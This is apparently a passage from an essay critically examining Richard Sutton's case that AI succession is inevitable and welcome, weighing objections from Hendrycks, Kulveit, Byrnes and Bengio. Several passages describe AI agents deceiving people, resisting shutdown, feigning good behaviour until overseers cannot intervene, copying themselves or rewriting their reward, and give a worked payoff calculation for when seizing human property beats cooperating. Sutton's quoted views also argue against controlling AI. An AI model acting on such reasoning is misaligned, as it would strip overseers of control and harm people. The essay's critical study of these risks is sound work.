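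At a 2023 debate in Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made a different historical objection to fears about AI. He claimed, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that there are virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. If animals count, this is false, since people wiped out the passenger pigeon and Steller's sea cow. Even if it were true, it wouldn't damage Sutton's argument, because he predicts a loss of power, not extermination. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he was trying to develop approaches that avoid dominance. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the most intelligent things inevitably gain power.

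A more serious objection is that an AI could be extremely capable and still act on someone else's behalf. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't specify whose goals they are. In reinforcement learning, the designers can choose the reward. If they managed to reward an agent for serving people's interests, greater intelligence would make it better at serving them.

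In his slides, Sutton argued that slavery is inherently adversarial and fails in the long run, so people who make super-intelligent slaves will end up with super-intelligent adversaries. But he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will, so his argument doesn't cover an AI that wants to help. To rule out willing servants, he would have to show that nobody can reliably build them, or that they wouldn't last.

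AI companies hope to build superintelligent AIs that serve people. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is supposed to do this, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In an April 2026 statement of principles, quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, Altman wrote that future power could be held by a handful of companies controlling superintelligence or decentralized among people. He did not list the possibility that AIs would hold it. By November he was less confident. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his and Brockman's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

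### Competition as a substitute for the fourth premise

Kulveit's group and Hendrycks both argue that people might lose power even if AIs obey them. They describe pressures that would push the world towards succession, which they regard as a danger to avert.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, bases his argument on evolution. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs will meet all three, because companies will use many different agents and copy the successful ones. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options, so on average it will earn more, and other companies will imitate it. Over many generations, the agents that spread would be those that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched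 off, even if nobody wanted this.

One objection is that people decide which AIs to copy, and customers generally want obedience, so selection could tame AIs as breeders turned wolves into dogs. Hendrycks anticipates part of this, arguing that an agent can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, and that people will have much less say in what gets copied once AIs develop the next generation of AIs. The comparison with dogs is therefore reassuring only while humans do the selecting. Hendrycks describes his scenario as speculative and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives it.

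*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence even if AIs aren't selfish. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on their work, spending and cooperation. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to cooperate. If AIs do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

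People would lose influence even if every AI followed its instructions, because companies without close human oversight would outcompete those that insisted on it. People also can't simply rely on one institution to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In 2015, Sutton predicted something similar for conventional humans. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't meet their basic needs.

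This is a better argument for succession than Sutton's own fourth premise because it explains how power would move to AIs and works even if intelligence has no natural tendency to seek power. It also makes the distinction between delegation and succession hard to maintain, since people might keep their formal right to overrule AIs long after losing the practical ability to do so.

The case for inevitability still depends on assumptions that could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, but only a permanent interruption would refute a prediction about the long run. A more important uncertainty is whether people will act while they still have the votes, the property and the armies. Kulveit and colleagues admitted in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but that doesn't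 show that none is possible.

### Inevitable or only likely

Sutton's stated confidence has varied. In 2015 he gave even human-level AI at most a 90% chance. In 2025 he told Patel that succession was inevitable and that all four premises seemed "sure to happen", though in summing up he softened the conclusion to "sort of inevitable". In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the universe's "inevitable next big step", but only as one way of looking at it.

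The 2015 estimate is the most careful of these, and it limits how confident he can be in the argument as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that he still gives researchers a 90% chance of success and each of the other three premises a 95% chance of being true if the rest are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 77%. If he gives every premise 90%, it falls to about 66%. Succession could also happen if one of the premises were false, for instance if a world government chose it, but premises like these can make it likely at most.

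Sutton's argument also has a gap, because AIs could gain power without gaining most of it. Large corporations have gained a great deal of power over the past two centuries without replacing governments. Sutton needs the further assumption that AIs would keep gaining power until they, or augmented humans, had more than everyone else. Competition might well have that effect, but his four premises don't guarantee it.

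The premises also don't specify when succession would happen. Sutton gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and succession could follow within years or take centuries. A treaty that delayed it for a hundred years would not prove him wrong, but it would matter enormously to everyone now alive. Hendrycks argues that delay should be acceptable even to people who want AI to spread through the cosmos. He estimates that they would lose at worst a few colonized galaxies for each year of delay, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

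The premises also do not determine what kind of AI would take over. Sutton expects many minds that share a single design. He told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn and then try to absorb their knowledge, but that this would be dangerous because the knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals. Javed adds that two of the largest systems could never fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. These are reasons to doubt that one mind will absorb all the rest, but they are little help in predicting what the many minds would want. Sutton's prediction would come true whether those minds were friendly or were the deceptive agents Hendrycks fears.

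Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly. He also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which implies that he thinks people have some influence over how succession happens. The participants in the Toronto debate agreed that culture and individual decisions can affect the course of technology.

Others make the same forecast without his optimism. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AIs would probably take over and that humanity was likely "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he called this his best guess and hoped he was wrong.

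## Whether succession should be welcomed

Sutton gives three reasons for welcoming succession: designing new minds would be a great human achievement, humanity has no special right to decide the future, and trying to control AI would do more harm than good. Critics call this view successionism.

Sutton gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The list of his talks copied by the Korean blogger fishpoint, in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, dates it to 7 July 2023. That month he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

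The succession Sutton predicts doesn't require anyone to die, but he has also considered human extinction. In a 2015 talk he asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He later told Lovely, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

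Steven Byrnes works on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) reports that Sutton denies hoping for AIs to wipe people out, and Byrnes judges him "mistaken rather than omnicidal". That seems fair, but Sutton's remarks suggest that he could accept human extinction, even without hoping for it, if worthwhile minds survived.

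### Pride in designed minds

Sutton told Patel that the universe has four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they themselves work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. In the fourth stage, makers will understand the minds they build, so they can change them deliberately, and those minds can design others.

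Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition. Thinkers have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, so he argues that succeeding would be a triumph for the humanities as well as for science. He said we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, he recommended embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

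The four stages are in chronological order, and a later stage can be worse than an earlier one. Sutton invites people to take the point of view of the universe, but dust and stars have no preferences. If the age of design is an improvement, something about the designed minds themselves must make it one.

Sutton's own method also weakens the contrast between design and replication. In his 2015 slides, he preferred what he called meta-design, in which people design only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. The makers of such an AI would understand how it learns but, much like parents, might know little about what it had come to believe or want.

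His remark to Lovely suggests that he would value the successors for their understanding, intelligence and consciousness. But a machine that met McCarthy's definition of intelligence could be excellent at achieving goals and feel nothing, so intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness. If machines like that replaced people altogether, there might be no one left for whom anything mattered, whereas if they only governed people, the world would still contain human joys and friendships.

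Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a related point in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Kulveit argues that because people don't yet understand consciousness, meaning or value, replacing humanity could destroy things nobody has understood, perhaps irreversibly. Kulveit is attacking successionism in general and quotes Sutton only as one example, but the argument applies directly to Sutton. It is a strong reason for delay, since a civilization that waits can still hand over power later.

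Kinship with AIs, like kinship with offspring, might make people care about their successors, but it doesn't show that the successors will use power well. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. If kinship with AIs is a matter of choice, as Sutton says, people also need a reason other than kinship to make that choice.

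Patel thought the comparison was better used to argue for giving AI good values. He said parents try to do this for their children, though they shouldn't plan their children's careers in detail. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton didn't dispute this, though he expected the children to develop values their parents would find strange anyway.

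In the same conversation, he had acknowledged that succession could turn out well or badly. Three months earlier, in Singapore, he had called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", according to NUS. Kulveit complains that successionists often make this kind of shift, defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then writing as if this supported the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them. Sutton's pride argument supports at most the modest claim.

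### Who is entitled to the future

Sutton ended his 2015 slides by advising people to lose their sense of entitlement and to include AIs in their circle of empathy. He returned to entitlement in his conversation with Patel. In answer to the point about the Nazis, he said that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He thinks humanity has not had "a super good track record" and considers the present situation "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

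Patel replied that a Russian in the early 1900s could have rightly thought the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned before supporting them.

Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should recognize their limits. He warned against feeling that things should always go our way because "we are here first", and asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants, because other people want different futures, which leads to conflict. He preferred that people work on their own goals and look after their families, which they can control much better than the universe.

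Sutton's point about ordinary people's lack of influence is true of individuals but much less true of populations. A single voter or soldier can rarely decide an election or stop a war, but governments need millions of both. Succession would take away that collective power, so even people with very little say in how the world is run have something to lose. They may have good reason to want more say rather than none.

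Sutton's modesty should also apply to the people building superintelligence. If it is aggressive to impose one's preferred future on everyone else, a few thousand researchers and investors should hesitate before starting a change that may be irreversible. Kulveit thinks living people have no right to make extinction-level decisions for all future generations, and that most people want their children to inherit the world. Successionists could therefore get their way mainly by force or trickery. That conclusion is too sweeping for milder kinds of succession, in which people might knowingly hand over power for comfort, but there is little sign that most people want even that. In an autumn 2023 interview, Lovely mentioned polling in which large majorities of Americans opposed creating superintelligence.

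In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Lovely interviewed Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. When Lovely mentioned a report that Google co-founder Larry Page considered arguments against superintelligence "speciesist", Bengio added that Sutton had made the same arguments as Page. "It gives me the creeps," he said. Bengio wants governments to make it a crime to work towards AIs that could overpower people and are designed to have interests of their own, as they have done with human cloning.

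Bengio objects that nobody knows what such AIs would do, and that creating them gambles with everyone's future. He doesn't claim to know that they would cause extinction. His objection answers the charge of entitlement better than a claim that humans are superior would, because people can object to being displaced without believing that they are better than whoever would displace them.

Sutton's condition is that change should be voluntary, which he called "a very important point". Whether this is consistent with his belief that succession is inevitable depends on what he means by voluntary.

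If Sutton means only that nobody should use force, the two beliefs are compatible. People could gradually hand their work and decisions to AI because each step made life easier, and the process could still be inevitable. But a person who refused every step would lose influence along with everyone else, and companies that refused would fall behind their competitors.

If Sutton means that everyone affected must agree, succession is not inevitable, because some people will certainly refuse. They would also need protection, probably through laws restricting the people who want to go ahead, and Sutton distrusts that kind of control over AI development. He seems to mean something between the two readings, but he hasn't explained what would count as consent.

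Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agrees with Sutton that people should think carefully about which futures are good and steer towards them (*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, 2025). But he doesn't accept that AI dominance is the only option, or that humans will always be unable to coordinate. If every available option leads to succession, the choice is hardly voluntary, so Sutton's own condition gives him a reason to want coordination to succeed.

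### Servants or citizens

Sutton's third argument is that enslaving AIs is morally wrong and likely to create superintelligent adversaries. He told the 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He proposed sharing power instead. AIs would compete and cooperate with people as people do with each other, and this would require social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms.

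At the Toronto debate in June 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who should have the authority to define an AI's goals. He thought AIs and humans could live together without perfect alignment, as people with different aims do. According to Rifat, he suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, but made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

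The exception is sensible, and it fits the slavery argument if people may control a self-driving car because it has no will of its own. But if they may control it because a car that chose its own goals could kill someone, the same reason applies much more strongly to a superintelligence.

The slavery argument doesn't apply to an AI that serves willingly, and Sutton has proposed how to build one. In a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and David Silver described agents that learn mainly from experience and that users could steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours". This proposal is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the arrogance of human goals, unless he meant it only for tools.

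Their plan is to let the user shape the reward. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a single reward. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct mistakes.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AIs will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but he expects this plan to produce agents that are indifferent to whether people live or die. His first objection is that the reward may not match what the user meant. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise all day and prevent anyone from switching it off.

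The agent may also learn something other than what the reward was meant to teach. A reinforcement learning agent plans using its value function, its learned predictions of future reward, and these can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The cleaning robot from the first section would keep heading for the kitchen for a while after someone moved its charger out of the kitchen. Each failed trip would lower its prediction, so it would soon stop going there. But if an agent's mistaken plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

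Developers currently deal with such problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes thinks this will work well, and make money, until agents can plan around it. A capable agent with the wrong goal would foresee that its programmers might intervene, and might behave well until they could no longer stop it.

Nobody has yet built an agent of this sort at the level Byrnes describes, so the evidence doesn't justify his certainty that a seemingly kind one would be pretending. He is more convincing when he explains why kindness can't be taken for granted. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and LLMs pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learns mainly from its own rewards would have neither source of kindness unless its designers found a way to supply one. Byrnes has worked on that problem for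 years and says he has no good solution.

Sutton told his Singapore audience that the dangers of AI are the fault of people, and that people should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves. He said that agents that grow up where cooperation is irrational won't cooperate, so he wants a world where cooperation comes naturally.

This is reasonable advice about agents that need one another. Byrnes replies that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperating serves its interests won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. Whether cooperation pays also depends on how much power each side has, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Sutton or Byrnes.

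Suppose an AI gains 3 units of reward a year by cooperating with people and gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. Cooperating forever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. It can instead seize people's property for a single gain of 5. If people can punish it afterwards, so that it earns only 1 a year, seizing is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9), or 14, and the AI does better to cooperate. If it becomes too powerful to punish and can earn 4 a year without anyone's help, seizing is worth 5 + 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9), or 41, so the environment that made cooperation rational when the AI was weak no longer does.

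Other AIs might do the punishing, and Sutton expects many AIs with different goals. They could keep one another in check, but they would not necessarily protect people. In the late eighteenth century, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided fighting one another partly by dividing Poland among themselves.

### Safety and central control

Sutton's political ideal is decentralized cooperation, in which many agents with different goals work together without a central authority. He said in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and he worries that central authorities will abuse their power, become authoritarian or burden people with rules. He sees cooperation as the source of everything good in the world. He thinks the politics of AI and the politics of people are much the same.

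Sutton traces the fear of AI to human history. According to fishpoint's summary, he said at Amii's Upper Bound conference in May 2023 that strong tribes had often enslaved or slaughtered weaker ones, so people naturally expect the same to happen between AIs and humans. He rejects the conclusion that people must control AI so that it benefits only them. But the history he cites is also evidence that large differences in power are dangerous.

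His worry about central authorities deserves serious attention even from people who reject the rest of his case, because a government or company with sole control of an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else. But many proposals for AI safety don't involve such an authority. Bengio, for example, wants national governments to register the largest models and withdraw approval from unsafe ones. An international agency would help them coordinate their rules, and countries that met a minimum standard would trade freely with one another and put up trade barriers against those that didn't.

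That is regulation, and Bengio would let only trustworthy developers build the most dangerous systems. But it is also cooperation between independent countries. Human cooperation already depends on courts and enforceable contracts, and the legal mechanisms Sutton called for in 2015 would need enforcement too. Sutton's objection is strongest against a single body with power over all AI, and weaker against rules like those for drugs and bridges, which Bengio uses as models.

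Sutton has called the doomers "out of line" and questioned their motives. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some companies may gain from rules that keep out competitors, but Bengio is asking for limits on the technology that made him famous.

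Kulveit offers a similar explanation of successionism. He argues that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, which conflicts with their wish to see themselves as good. They can relieve this tension by adopting an ideology that makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future, so such an ideology is likely to spread among them. He lists the idea that AIs are our children as one of successionism's ingredients and quotes Sutton. Kulveit acknowledges that his account explains why such ideas spread, not whether they are true. Sutton's remark about who benefits from fear likewise doesn't show whether the fear is justified.
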